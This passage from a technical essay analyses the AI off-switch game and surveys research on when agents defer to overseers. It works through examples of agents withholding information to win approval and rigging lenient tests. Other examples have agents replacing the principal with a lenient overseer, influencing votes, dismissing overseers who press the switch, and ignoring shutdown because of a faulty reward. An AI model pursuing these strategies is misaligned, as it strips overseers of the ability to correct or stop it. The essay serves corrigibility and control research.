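The advantage switches to the manual at a β of about 1.3. A very noisy person needs to see the large stakes in order to pay attention at all. Emmons and colleagues prove that information never hurts someone who is noisy enough, and that it does hurt someone who is careful enough if it only changes how much better the best option is. (The second statement appears in print with its inequality reversed, but the proof agrees with the example.)

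The same arithmetic holds for an overseer who applies the logistic policy to her estimate of U. More information raises the value of deferring to her if her estimate always stays within 2.4β of zero, and lowers that value if her estimate is always above 2.4β or always below −2.4β. This is because the curve u/(1 + e^(−u/β)) is convex within 2.4β of zero and concave beyond it.

Giving the overseer more detail can therefore lead the agent to act without consulting her. Suppose an action has a 97.5% chance of being good. A good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and a bad one is worth −4. An inspector sends the overseer a report that the agent does not see, but the agent decides whether the report is short or full. The short report says only whether the action is good or bad, while the full one gives its exact value. With β = 1, deferring is worth 3.83 if she gets the short report and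 3.76 if she gets the full one, while acting at once is worth 3.80. The agent therefore chooses the short report and defers to her. If a rule guarantees her the full report, the agent acts at once instead.

### When information buys deference

These examples cover every combination of payoff and deference.

| What the overseer learns | Agent's payoff | How often the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| The type of code, in the file-deletion game | 1.75 → 2 | half the time → always |
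| The full version number, in the variant | 1 → 1.33 | always → half the time |
| The exact number, when she ignores why the agent asks | 0.5 → 0.33 | half the time → always |
| The exact value of the action, when she is noisy | 3.83 → 3.80 | always → never |

Two conditions account for the differences. The first is that the overseer is rational and draws the right conclusion from the agent's request. If this holds, information cannot lower the payoff; if it fails, a value learner may prefer to keep her ignorant. The second is that she ends up knowing everything relevant that the agent knows. Without this, information is not guaranteed to make waiting an optimal policy. If only the second condition fails, a value learner will willingly inform her but may then bypass her more often.

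A complete explanation must also add more to the agent's payoff than the work of explaining takes away. In the file-deletion game, telling the human the type of code raises the payoff from 1.75 to 2, so the agent explains itself only if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 0.25 on average. If the reduction is larger, it runs legacy code without asking. If engineers prevent the agent from bypassing the human, its best option without explaining is to shut itself down whenever the code is legacy, which yields 1.25. It would then accept an average reduction of up to 0.75 to explain. As with training, a secure switch gives the agent more reason to inform the overseer.

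*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* examines what happens when each message from the human to the machine lowers the payoff. If deferring requires an extra message, a machine that is certain of the human's utility never defers, because even a perfectly rational human could only confirm what it already believes. The paper advises people who value the off switch not to penalise such messages. In 1,000 simulated cases, a machine learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to defer. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a version that kept only its best estimate never did.

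### Requests that carry information

The agent's request may itself be the easiest way to inform an overseer. In Tong's warehouse example, an operator who treats a request as a sign of danger can stop the harmful grasp without understanding shelf brackets. Without a warning, she would not step in, because she puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and would act only if it were above about 34%. Averaged over safe and dangerous days, requests that she takes as warnings raise the payoff by 96 compared with never asking, so the payoff and the amount of oversight increase together.

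If she does not treat requests as warnings at first, she could learn from accidents instead. The robot keeps making the grasp, and 90% of the time a stack topples or an item falls, which would never happen with a sound shelf. On average, she learns after just over one dangerous grasp, and each one has an expected loss of 840.

Tong also considers a robot that asks even though it knows that she will ignore the request this time. It loses 100 now, but she remembers the warning and oversees later grasps. The robot, a value learner, accepts this loss to create an overseer who will stop it. If the robot counts each round as worth 90% of the one before, always asking about the hazard is better than never asking when the chance that she cares about the damage is above about 13%. Tong leaves open whether always asking is also better than letting her learn from accidents.

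### An agent that wants approval

An approval seeker can gain by withholding information from its overseer. Suppose a rational overseer initially shares the agent's belief that an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. If she learns nothing more, she expects a gain of 2 and always allows the action. If she learns its true value, she allows it only 60% of the time. The approval seeker therefore keeps her uninformed so that she always approves. A value learner would tell her everything, because deferring to her is worth 6 if she is informed and 2 if she is not.

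When the action has only a 0.4 chance of being good, an uninformed overseer would always press the switch. A fully informed overseer would allow the action 40% of the time. Suppose, however, that the approval seeker can commit to a test that every good action passes and two thirds of bad actions also pass. An action that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the overseer expects it to be worth exactly zero and allows it. As a result, 80% of actions go ahead, and half of those are harmful. The principal gains nothing on average, compared with 4 if the overseer had known the truth.

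The overseer in this case may have no false beliefs, since she may know exactly how lenient the test is. Engineers who checked only whether the agent's statements to her were true would find nothing wrong. They would also have to check what the agent could have shown her but didn't.

Training the overseer follows a similar pattern. If the agent's belief about U is normal and the overseer follows the logistic policy, lowering β makes her more likely to give permission when μ is positive and less likely when μ is negative. An agent that seeks approval would therefore improve her judgement before proposing an action it expects to be good, and try to confuse her before proposing one it expects to be bad.

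## Whose preferences count once the switch changes hands?

In every case so far, the overseers have judged actions by the same principal's utility and have differed only in skill, leniency or knowledge. Real people also want different things. If the agent can pass the switch to someone else, its designers have to decide whom it serves afterwards. It could serve one named principal regardless of who holds the switch, or it could serve the current holder. In the original game these objectives are the same, because the one human is both principal and holder.

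### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann values an action at +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the agent does not know which. Bob values it at +5 for certain. Both are perfectly rational.

| Holder of the switch | Chance of a press | Value to an agent that serves Ann | Value to an agent that serves the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0% | 0 | 5 |

An agent that serves Ann leaves the switch with her. She allows the action only if she gains from it, so leaving the switch with her is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. Appointing Bob would be worth 0 to this agent, because he would allow the action either way. An agent that serves whoever holds the switch appoints Bob and expects 5. It gains nothing from approval itself and would obey Bob if he pressed the switch, but he never does because he has no reason to.

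Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent gains nothing by deferring when it is certain of the overseer's preferences. An agent that serves whoever holds the switch can reach that certainty by changing the overseer. Under Ann, its incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.5. Under Bob, acting at once and deferring are both worth 5, so Δ is 0.

Such an agent does not always choose someone who never presses the switch. Suppose a third person, Carol, is rational and values the action at +12 or −12 with equal chance. She would press half of the time, but choosing her would still have an expected value of 6, which is more than choosing Bob. This comparison requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and the game does not provide one. If engineers recorded Bob's values in units a hundred times as large, the expected value of choosing him would fall to 0.05 and the agent would keep Ann,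 even though neither person's preferences had changed. An agent that serves Ann avoids this problem because it measures every outcome on her scale.

Engineers could instead divide each person's values by the largest she might have, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. Carol and Ann are then worth 0.5 each and Bob is worth 1. No holder can be worth more than 1, and only someone who is certain to value the action at the maximum is worth 1, so this remedy makes the agent favour people who will never press the switch.

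An agent could also serve both people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study agents that maximise the sum of several people's payoffs. If Ann's stakes were ±8 instead of ±1, such an agent would leave the switch with her. An action that she allows is worth 8 + 5 = 13 to the pair, and she allows half of the actions, so her holding the switch is worth 6.5 on average. Bob's holding it is worth 5, because Ann's losses still count in the sum. An agent that served only the holder would still choose Bob, because Bob would get 5 from holding the switch and Ann would get 4. Fickinger and colleagues warn, however, that people may misrepresent their preferences to influence the agent in their favour.

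### When an outsider makes the better overseer

An agent that serves Ann may still give the switch to someone else, because Ann makes mistakes. Suppose her value for the action, U, and an outsider's value for it, W, both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The outsider is rational and allows the action if W is zero or more. When the outsider's value is W, Ann's is ρW on average, so deferring to the outsider is worth

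V = ρ E[max(W, 0)] = ρ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40ρ

Ann follows the logistic policy with β = 1. Since μ is 0, deferring to her is worth σ²E[π′], or about 0.21. Deferring to the outsider is worth more to Ann than deferring to Ann herself if the correlation is above about 0.52. At that correlation, each of them decides against Ann's interests about a third of the time.

| Ann's noise level β | Value of deferring to Ann | Correlation above which the outsider is worth more |
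|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

An outsider can be worth more than Ann without being perfectly rational. An outsider with noise level β is worth ρ times what Ann would be worth at that noise level. At β = 0.25 he is worth 0.36ρ, which is more than Ann is worth at β = 1 if the correlation ρ is above 0.57. If the outsider is rational, it matters only whether he is for or against the action, not how strongly he feels about it.

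An optimistic agent also prefers lenient overseers when they are outsiders. If the mean for Ann is μ and the correlation is ρ, the best rational outsider has a mean of μ/ρ. For example, if μ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.6, the agent would like an outsider with a mean of 0.5, who is keener on the action than Ann is.

### What Ann loses

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has estimated it correctly. The outsider's decisions are worth 0.32 to Ann and her own are worth 0.21, so she gains on average by losing the switch, though she can no longer stop the action.

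Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this loss precise with the example of a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. Under one policy, the chatbot leaves the user's decision alone and obeys it. Under another, it manipulates him and does the opposite of what he then asks, but still shuts down whenever he would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt call both policies *shutdown aligned*, because the chatbot stops when it should. But if the user's wishes change and he comes to want simply to be obeyed, the manipulative policy gives him an expected utility of −1, which is worse than shutting down.

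An agent is *non-obstructive* if the human would do at least as well with it as with a shutdown, even after changing her mind. The human is *vigilant* if she asks for a shutdown whenever, as far as she can tell, continuing would be worse for her. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive for a broad class of changes of mind, those that leave her vigilance intact, if and only if it shuts down when told to and ensures that she is vigilant. They add that an agent can have these properties only in relation to a particular human.

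The outsider fails a similar test. If Ann changed her mind and the correlation went from 0.8 to −0.8, his decisions would be worth −0.32 to her. If she held the switch herself, she would still get 0.21, because she acts on whatever values she has. Ann is not fully vigilant, because she is noisy and sometimes fails to press when she should. An attentive agent might notice the change and give the switch back, but Ann's control would then depend on what the agent had learned about her rather than on what she pressed.

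Designers could make the agent value Ann's control of the switch for its own sake. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes systems whose overriding aim is to keep designated people able to correct them. In one of its examples, an agent hurries to the sidewalk because its principal would find it hard to correct a damaged agent. If the agent assigns Ann's control a value of c in addition to the value of the outcomes, it replaces her only when 0.40ρ exceeds 0.21 + c. If c is above 0.19, it would not replace her even with a rational outsider who shared all her values.

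### Choosing a goal by choosing a person

An agent that serves whoever holds the switch learns its goal from that person, and it can influence who that person is. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. A goal here is a reward function, which scores every possible course of events. In their running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the parent's answer determines the child's goal. The example makes banking the easier goal to achieve, so a child who aims to be a banker can expect a score of 10, while one who aims to be a doctor can expect only 1.

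| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal chance | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance, independently | Can change the goal, but not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Decides the goal | Riggable |

Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the state of the world alone fixes how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. With e for the state of the world and h for everything the agent has done and seen, this means that

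P(R | h) = Σₑ P(R | e) P(e | h)

where P(R | e) does not depend on what the agent does. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the middle row of the table shows that the reverse can fail. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", neither career is the right one until the child asks.

Armstrong and colleagues worry mainly about agents that manipulate a human teacher, but the child in their example manipulates nobody. The child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask, and both parents answer honestly. Similarly, an agent that appointed Bob and then faithfully did what he wanted would deceive nobody. Appointment can also change the goal much further than persuasion can, because an agent can only persuade Ann of views she is capable of holding, while an agent that can replace her can choose from the preferences of everyone in the pool.

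In the Ann and Bob example, the agent's learning is riggable because its choice of overseer changes the utility function it expects to serve. That function gives the action an average value of 0 if the agent appoints Ann and 5 if it appoints Bob.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the score by 1 whichever career is right. If she is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor", the child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father scores 1. Now suppose moving the switch to Bob harms Ann and Bob by 3 each. An agent that serves the holder expects 5 − 3 = 2 from the move and 0.5 from staying with Ann, so it moves the switch. Ann and Bob would each have been better off by 3 if it had carried out the action without moving the switch. The agent would accept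 harm of up to 4.5 to each of them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with unriggable learning never makes this kind of sacrifice.

Their experiments with a small simulated grid showed a different fault. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Until it asked, it gave the banker and doctor reward functions equal weight, so it pursued the banker's money and expected a score of 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. An agent that serves whoever holds the switch could have a similar reason to keep that position vacant, if during the vacancy it serves a mixture of goals that is easier to satisfy than the next holder's.

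An agent can have reasons to interfere even with an unriggable learning process. Suppose Ann wants the garden wet tomorrow and Bob wants it dry, and rain is as likely as sun. Under the rota, Ann holds the switch if it is sunny and Bob holds it if it rains, so the agent has work to do either way. If the agent can swap the rota today, Ann will hold the switch if it rains and Bob if it is sunny, and whoever holds it will get what they want without the agent doing anything. Each still has an even chance of holding the switch, so the average goal is unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and its goal is to win with that colour. If the program can reverse its goal before the toss, it does so, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

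### Changing preferences and changing people

A person's preferences can change while they hold the switch. In an example from the essay *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, a principal tells the agent on Monday to buy apples every week and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. It seems obvious that the agent should buy oranges, but according to the essay, this is hard to derive from corrigibility alone. The right choice is less obvious when Monday's order comes from Ann and Tuesday's from Bob, who took the switch from her overnight.

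In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for an AI that serves one person whose preferences change, partly because of the AI. They suggest their model could also cover a group's changing preferences. Six of the objectives have clear counterparts when the switch passes from one person to another.

| Preferences that count when one person changes | Counterpart when the holder changes |
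|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Each holder's, while she has the switch |
| Her final ones | The last holder's |
| Her initial ones | The first holder's |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Those of whoever would have had the switch without the agent |
| One set that designers consider correct | A named principal's |
| All that she could come to have | Every possible holder's |

Serving each moment's preferences rewards an AI for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man who does not want to see them. The first exposure is worth −100 by his preferences at the time, but it makes him a believer who values each further exposure at +100. If the AI plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is always to show him conspiracy theories.

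The same arithmetic applies to a change of holder. Suppose the agent proposes an action every day, each worth the same as before, and Ann values the loss of her switch at −20. Each day under Bob is worth 4.5 more than a day under Ann, so the agent replaces her if it expects to work for at least five more days. If only the last holder's preferences count, the agent ignores Ann's −20 and replaces her even for a single action.

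Serving the first holder protects Ann if she held the switch first, but if Bob did, the agent would try to keep it with him and return it to him whenever someone else took it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show how such entrenchment arises in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated agent starts with a goal that wrongly rewards it for gathering rocks, and its user would change the goal to gathering diamonds if the agent passed by. An agent that judges the future by its present goal, and foresees that a new goal would change its behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

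The last objective in the table comes from Carroll and colleagues themselves. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that no other can beat under some preferences without doing worse under others. If the two possible versions of Ann count separately, leaving the switch with her passes the test, because neither Bob nor either version of Ann can end up worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Appointing Bob fails, because the version of Ann who dislikes the action would lose 1. But if even one possible holder of the switch objected to every action, the objective would permit the agent only to do nothing.

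Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either reward undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Replacing the overseer has a further drawback, because after Bob takes over, Ann still wants what she wanted before, but the agent no longer counts her preferences. By contrast, a man who becomes a conspiracy theorist no longer holds his earlier view and may be glad that he changed.

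### Serving whoever a legitimate process appoints

Designers have practical reasons to want a middle ground between an agent that serves one named principal and an agent that serves whoever holds the switch. A named principal may die or lose her access keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents that keep running without a principal "feralized" and points out that current proposals for governing AI agents all assume someone is still overseeing them. An agent that serves whoever holds the switch would serve a thief who stole it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions.

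The agent could therefore serve whoever is appointed by a legitimate process, such as a will, a company board's decision or an election. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by some democratic process may be better than control by individual users, who can make harmful requests. They add that a democratic process may produce such requests too.

The agent cannot learn from the payoffs which processes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story about the same mathematical model can make an AI's influence seem welcome instead of sinister. Similarly, Ann's and Bob's payoffs are the same whether Bob won an election or bribed a locksmith. People also disagree about legitimacy in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. An article in Lawfare objects that the document ranks the models' "principals" with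 Anthropic as the ultimate authority, and that it borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product.

Even if everyone agrees on the process, the agent may be able to influence it. Suppose a vote gives the switch to Bob with probability q and to Ann otherwise. An agent that serves the winner expects

0.5(1 − q) + 5q = 0.5 + 4.5q

Raising Bob's chance by ten percentage points is worth 0.45 to the agent, nearly as much as the whole benefit of deferring to Ann. The agent might do this without breaking any rule, such as by publicising true facts that favour Bob or proposing a convenient date for the vote. If it can move q from 0 to 1, it is in the same position as an agent that serves whoever holds the switch and chooses the holder itself. The process protects Ann only to the extent that the agent cannot sway it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost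 certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, and the right to replace the holder allows such a modification.

An agent that serves Ann specifically also has a reason to influence the vote. If it expects her to be replaced by a rational outsider whose preferences have a correlation of 0.3 with hers, and whose decisions are therefore worth only 0.12 to her, it would give up as much as 0.09 of her utility to prevent that. If the correlation were 0.8, it would campaign for the outsider.

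Designers could define the switch's legitimate holder as the person the selection process would have chosen if the agent had not influenced it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour can write the goal itself. Doing so has no effect on its goal if it must instead pursue the one people would have put there had they never turned it on.

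Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that uses this definition may disregard a real correction if people would not have made it under the hypothetical conditions. Suppose voters remove Bob because of harm the agent did while serving him. If the agent had stayed inactive, it would have done no harm and Bob would have kept his post, so the agent continues to serve Bob.

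## What happens if the agent misjudges its overseers?

So far, the agent has known how often each overseer errs and in which direction. It sometimes preferred a like-minded overseer, but it never mistook a good judge for a bad one. A real agent would have to estimate how well people judge, and it might have little evidence except their past verdicts. Even a value learner trying to find the best judge can then end up avoiding the people who press the switch.

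### Agreement looks like competence

Suppose each action is worth +10 or −10, and the agent is 80% sure that any given one is good. It gives even odds that a new overseer is competent, meaning that she is right 90% of the time, or that she flips a coin. A competent overseer would allow 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of these actions and stop 26%, while a coin-flipper would stop half. By Bayes' rule, the agent's credence that she is competent becomes

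after a press: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

after an approval: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%

If engineers have made the switch impossible to bypass but let the agent pick an overseer for each new action, these small shifts determine whom it picks. A competent overseer is worth 7 to the agent and a coin-flipper is worth 3, so an untried person is worth 5. Someone who has just allowed an action is worth 5.4, and someone who has just pressed the switch 4.4. The agent therefore keeps an overseer who allows its action and replaces one who presses the switch, as an approval seeker might, even though it places no value on approval.

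The agent also learns less about the action from the press. If the agent knew that the overseer was competent, her press would lower its confidence in the action from 80% to 31%. If she may be flipping a coin, the same press lowers it only to 63%, because the agent attributes part of the disagreement to her possible incompetence. An agent that only consulted her would drop the action in the first case and go ahead in the second.

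Economists have studied this effect in the news business. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) model a reader who reasons correctly but does not know how good a newspaper is. She infers that it is better when its reports match what she already expected. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

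People do judge a source's reliability by whether its claims match what they already expect. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) describes this as one of two strategies left to someone who cannot check a source's record. The other is to assume some moderate level of reliability. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), participants rated sources as more reliable after hearing them make claims the participants expected.

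An overseer who wants to keep her post has the same motive as the newspapers. If she knows how the agent judges her, she can keep the switch by approving everything. After ten approvals in a row, the agent would be 98% sure that she is competent, because it has considered only two kinds of people. If it had started out thinking she was equally likely to be competent, a coin-flipper or a rubber stamp, ten approvals would have left it 95% sure that she was a rubber stamp. Even then, the first one or two approvals would give it no reason to be suspicious.

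### When the inference is right

This behavior is reasonable if the agent's belief about its actions is sound. When 80% of actions are good, competent people press less often than coin-flippers, so a press is evidence of incompetence. Replacing an overseer after her first press raises the expected value of the next action from 5 to 5.24, which benefits the principal. The agent's credence that the overseer is competent also has no built-in drift, because the agent expects it to move to 60% with probability 0.62 and to 34% with probability 0.38, which averages out to the initial 50%.

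Suppose the agent still thinks that 80% of the actions are good when only 20% are. A competent overseer now presses the switch 74% of the time, so the agent usually dismisses her after one verdict, while it keeps a coin-flipper half of the time. The same rule for replacing overseers now lowers the value of the next action by 0.24. Collecting more verdicts makes matters worse. After ten, a competent overseer will typically have pressed seven times and a coin-flipper five, and the agent will give the competent overseer a 3% chance of being competent and the coin-flipper a 21% chance. This reversal happens whenever fewer than half of the actions are good, and it is most severe when very few are, which is when the principal most needs someone to press the switch.

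Evidence about outcomes can correct the error. If the agent learns whether an action was good, it can check the verdict directly and no longer needs its 80% in the calculation. A correct verdict multiplies the odds that the overseer is competent by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, whichever way the overseer decided. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, there is likewise less slant when readers receive independent evidence of what happened.

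In the off-switch game, however, an action the overseer stops has no outcome. The agent can therefore check her approvals but not her decisions to press the switch, unless someone investigates what the stopped action would have done. The table gives the typical factor by which one verdict multiplies the agent's odds that the overseer is competent, when the agent believes 80% of its actions are good but only 20% are.

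| What the agent sees | Competent overseer | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Verdicts and outcomes of allowed actions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Verdicts and outcomes of all actions | 1.45 | 0.60 |

Outcomes of allowed actions are enough to put the two people in the right order. But the competent overseer's odds still fall with each verdict, so the agent would rather have somebody new than keep her. Only when engineers also investigate the stopped actions does her reputation rise. (An agent that revised its 80% as the harmful outcomes came in would recover sooner.)

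An agent that can bypass its overseers may never collect this evidence. It expects a value of 6 from acting at once and 5 from asking an untried overseer, so it asks nobody and gets no verdicts to learn from.

### The best-looking overseer

Estimates can mislead the agent even if they are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because that option's estimate is likely to be too high.

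*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof in two steps. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. That second error is zero on average, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

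The effect grows with the number of candidates. If all of them are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner of two looks 0.56 standard deviations better than it is. The figure is 0.85 with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the candidates reduce the effect, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a 2007 correction, they raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

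Picking the wrong one of ten equally good overseers does no direct harm, but the agent can lose value if it overestimates its pick when comparing that person with another option. Suppose ten untried people are each worth 5, and the agent estimates their values with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.5, so the agent defers to that person, who is worth only 5, instead of acting at once, which it believes is worth 6.

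The comparison with the principal's own appointee is more troubling. Suppose she has held the switch for years, so the agent knows that she is worth exactly 5, and nine newcomers are also worth 5 each. The chance that at least one newcomer looks better than she does is 1 − (½)⁹, or 99.8%. The agent will almost certainly drop her for a replacement who is no better, and on average it would give up about 1.5 of the principal's utility to do so. A long record puts an overseer at a disadvantage here because the agent can't overrate someone whose value it already knows.

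Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and mix it with a prior estimate. In the normal case, if overseers in general have values with mean m and variance t², and the agent's estimate v has error variance s², the adjusted value is

m + (v − m) × t² / (t² + s²)

Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, and noisier estimates more strongly. If the prior is right, the agent no longer expects its choice to turn out worse than estimated, since the adjusted value already accounts for luck in the estimate.

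When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the winner's estimated value but not which overseer the agent chooses. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that shrinkage can also change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Let m = 5 and t = 1, and suppose the agent estimates a newcomer's value at 8 with a standard error of 2, and a veteran's at 7 with a standard error of 0.5. The newcomer's value shrinks to 5.6 and the veteran's to 6.6, so the agent now keeps the veteran.

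Ben-Haim asks where the prior for this remedy is supposed to come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing which charitable projects to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand their uncertainty poorly. Mudd and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They tested a version of the method in simulations and on data from Meta, and it beat existing methods even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong, though it did best when its prior was right.

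Shrinkage cannot correct every error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the treatment that looks best delivers none of its promised benefit, even though the model predicts well overall, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts evaluate the model on separate data. The model is wrong only where data are sparse, and the search for the best treatment leads there. An agent could likewise judge ordinary overseers accurately and still pick an unusual one whom it badly misjudges.

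Shrinkage also doesn't correct the error from the previous example, in which the agent overrated its own actions. That error makes the agent underrate every competent overseer. As the agent collects more verdicts, s² falls and it shrinks its estimates less, so it ends up relying almost entirely on the biased record.

### A wrong reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that an agent can follow the off-switch game's recommended approach to learning from people and still ignore them if engineers have made a mistake in its code. In the main example, a game, a person gives an AI system orders that it may disobey. The system can take a risky action, worth 2 to her if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, or a safe action worth 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only she knows which is correct.

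In 90% of cases the system has the correct formula, 2 − 52θ. In the other 10% a programmer has reversed a sign, and the system uses 2 + 52θ. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both higher than the safe one, so it would choose the risky action whatever the person taught it about θ. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in each of the remaining cases, so the game has a negative expected value for her whatever she does.

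Carey then adds an off switch that the overseer can use once the system has started on the risky path. The faulty system ignores the switch because shutting down is worth 0 and it calculates that continuing is worth at least 2. It assumes that the overseer gives the best order except for rare random errors. Since its formula never rates shutting down as best, it must interpret an order to shut down as one of those errors.

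The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply when the agent misjudges its overseers, because it requires the agent to have correct beliefs about what the person wants. Carey argues that this requirement defeats the purpose of an off switch, which is meant for cases in which everything else has gone wrong. If the setup were changed slightly, a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as a reversed sign.

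Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order makes the overseer's average payoff positive. The overseer orders the safe action and then a shutdown. A working system takes the safe action and earns her 1, a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, and the average is 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a way to avoid the switch, it does so, and the average is negative again. Carey also tries rewarding the system for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the system would have gained by continuing, a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the system avoid it.

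If the faulty system could choose between a competent overseer and one who never orders a shutdown, it could avoid the hard-coded switch by choosing the second. It would slightly prefer him from the start, because it expects the competent overseer to order a shutdown by mistake now and then. It assumes fewer than 1% of her orders are errors and thinks continuing is worth 28 on average, so it would give up at most 0.28 to have him instead. A modest penalty for changing overseers would therefore keep it with her, but only until it began to learn from her decisions. After seeing her order a few shutdowns, it would conclude that she was a poor judge and be willing to give up much more to replace her.

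Evidence about outcomes does not help this agent, because the agent scores outcomes with the same faulty formula. If it sees every outcome of the ±10 actions but reads good as bad and bad as good, an overseer who is right 90% of the time seems to be wrong 90% of the time. Each of her verdicts typically multiplies the agent's odds that she is competent by 0.25, compared with 0.60 for a coin-flipper, so more accurate overseers lose the switch faster.

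A wider choice of overseers can protect the principal when the agent misjudges only one of them. Suppose the agent is right that 80% of its actions are good but wrongly believes that the principal's appointee judges no better than a coin flip. It estimates that deferring to her is worth 3 and acting at once is worth 6, so it bypasses her, and 20% of its actions do harm. If the pool also contains someone whom it correctly believes to be 90% accurate, it defers to that person for an expected 7, and only 2% of actions do harm. But if the agent is wrong about its actions or its goal, that error distorts its view of everyone in the pool, and a wider choice makes it easier to find someone who will not object.

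Some errors about people are harmless. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain a person's orders will act the same way even if it misjudges how noisy her orders are. The error only multiplies all its estimates of her preferences by the same number, which leaves the best action unchanged. This result does not hold when the robot learns from several people. If it overestimates how careful one person is relative to another, it gives that person's orders too much weight and may infer preferences that fit neither of them.

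Milli and colleagues also proposed the test, described earlier, in which a robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model explains the orders it receives. Carey shows how a faulty system could pass such a test. Suppose the system represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the better one, her order appears to match the system's prediction perfectly. After the trial period, the system carries out the worse one every time. More overseers would not expose this fault, because the system would still treat the two actions as the same.

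### Agents that avoid learning or mishear the answer

Carey's agents learn from people but have a fault in their code. Neth argues that even an agent without such a fault might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to refuse free evidence, because in the worst case the evidence misleads it. Neth adds that the same is true of an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of precise ones.

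Giving weight to bad outcomes does not by itself make an agent choose lenient overseers. Consider the earlier action with a 60% chance of being good, for which the lax overseer had an expected value of 4 and the strict one 3. Suppose the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of its probability. It then values the two overseers as follows:

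lax: −10 + 10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.6² = 0

strict: 0 + 10 × 0.3² = 0.9

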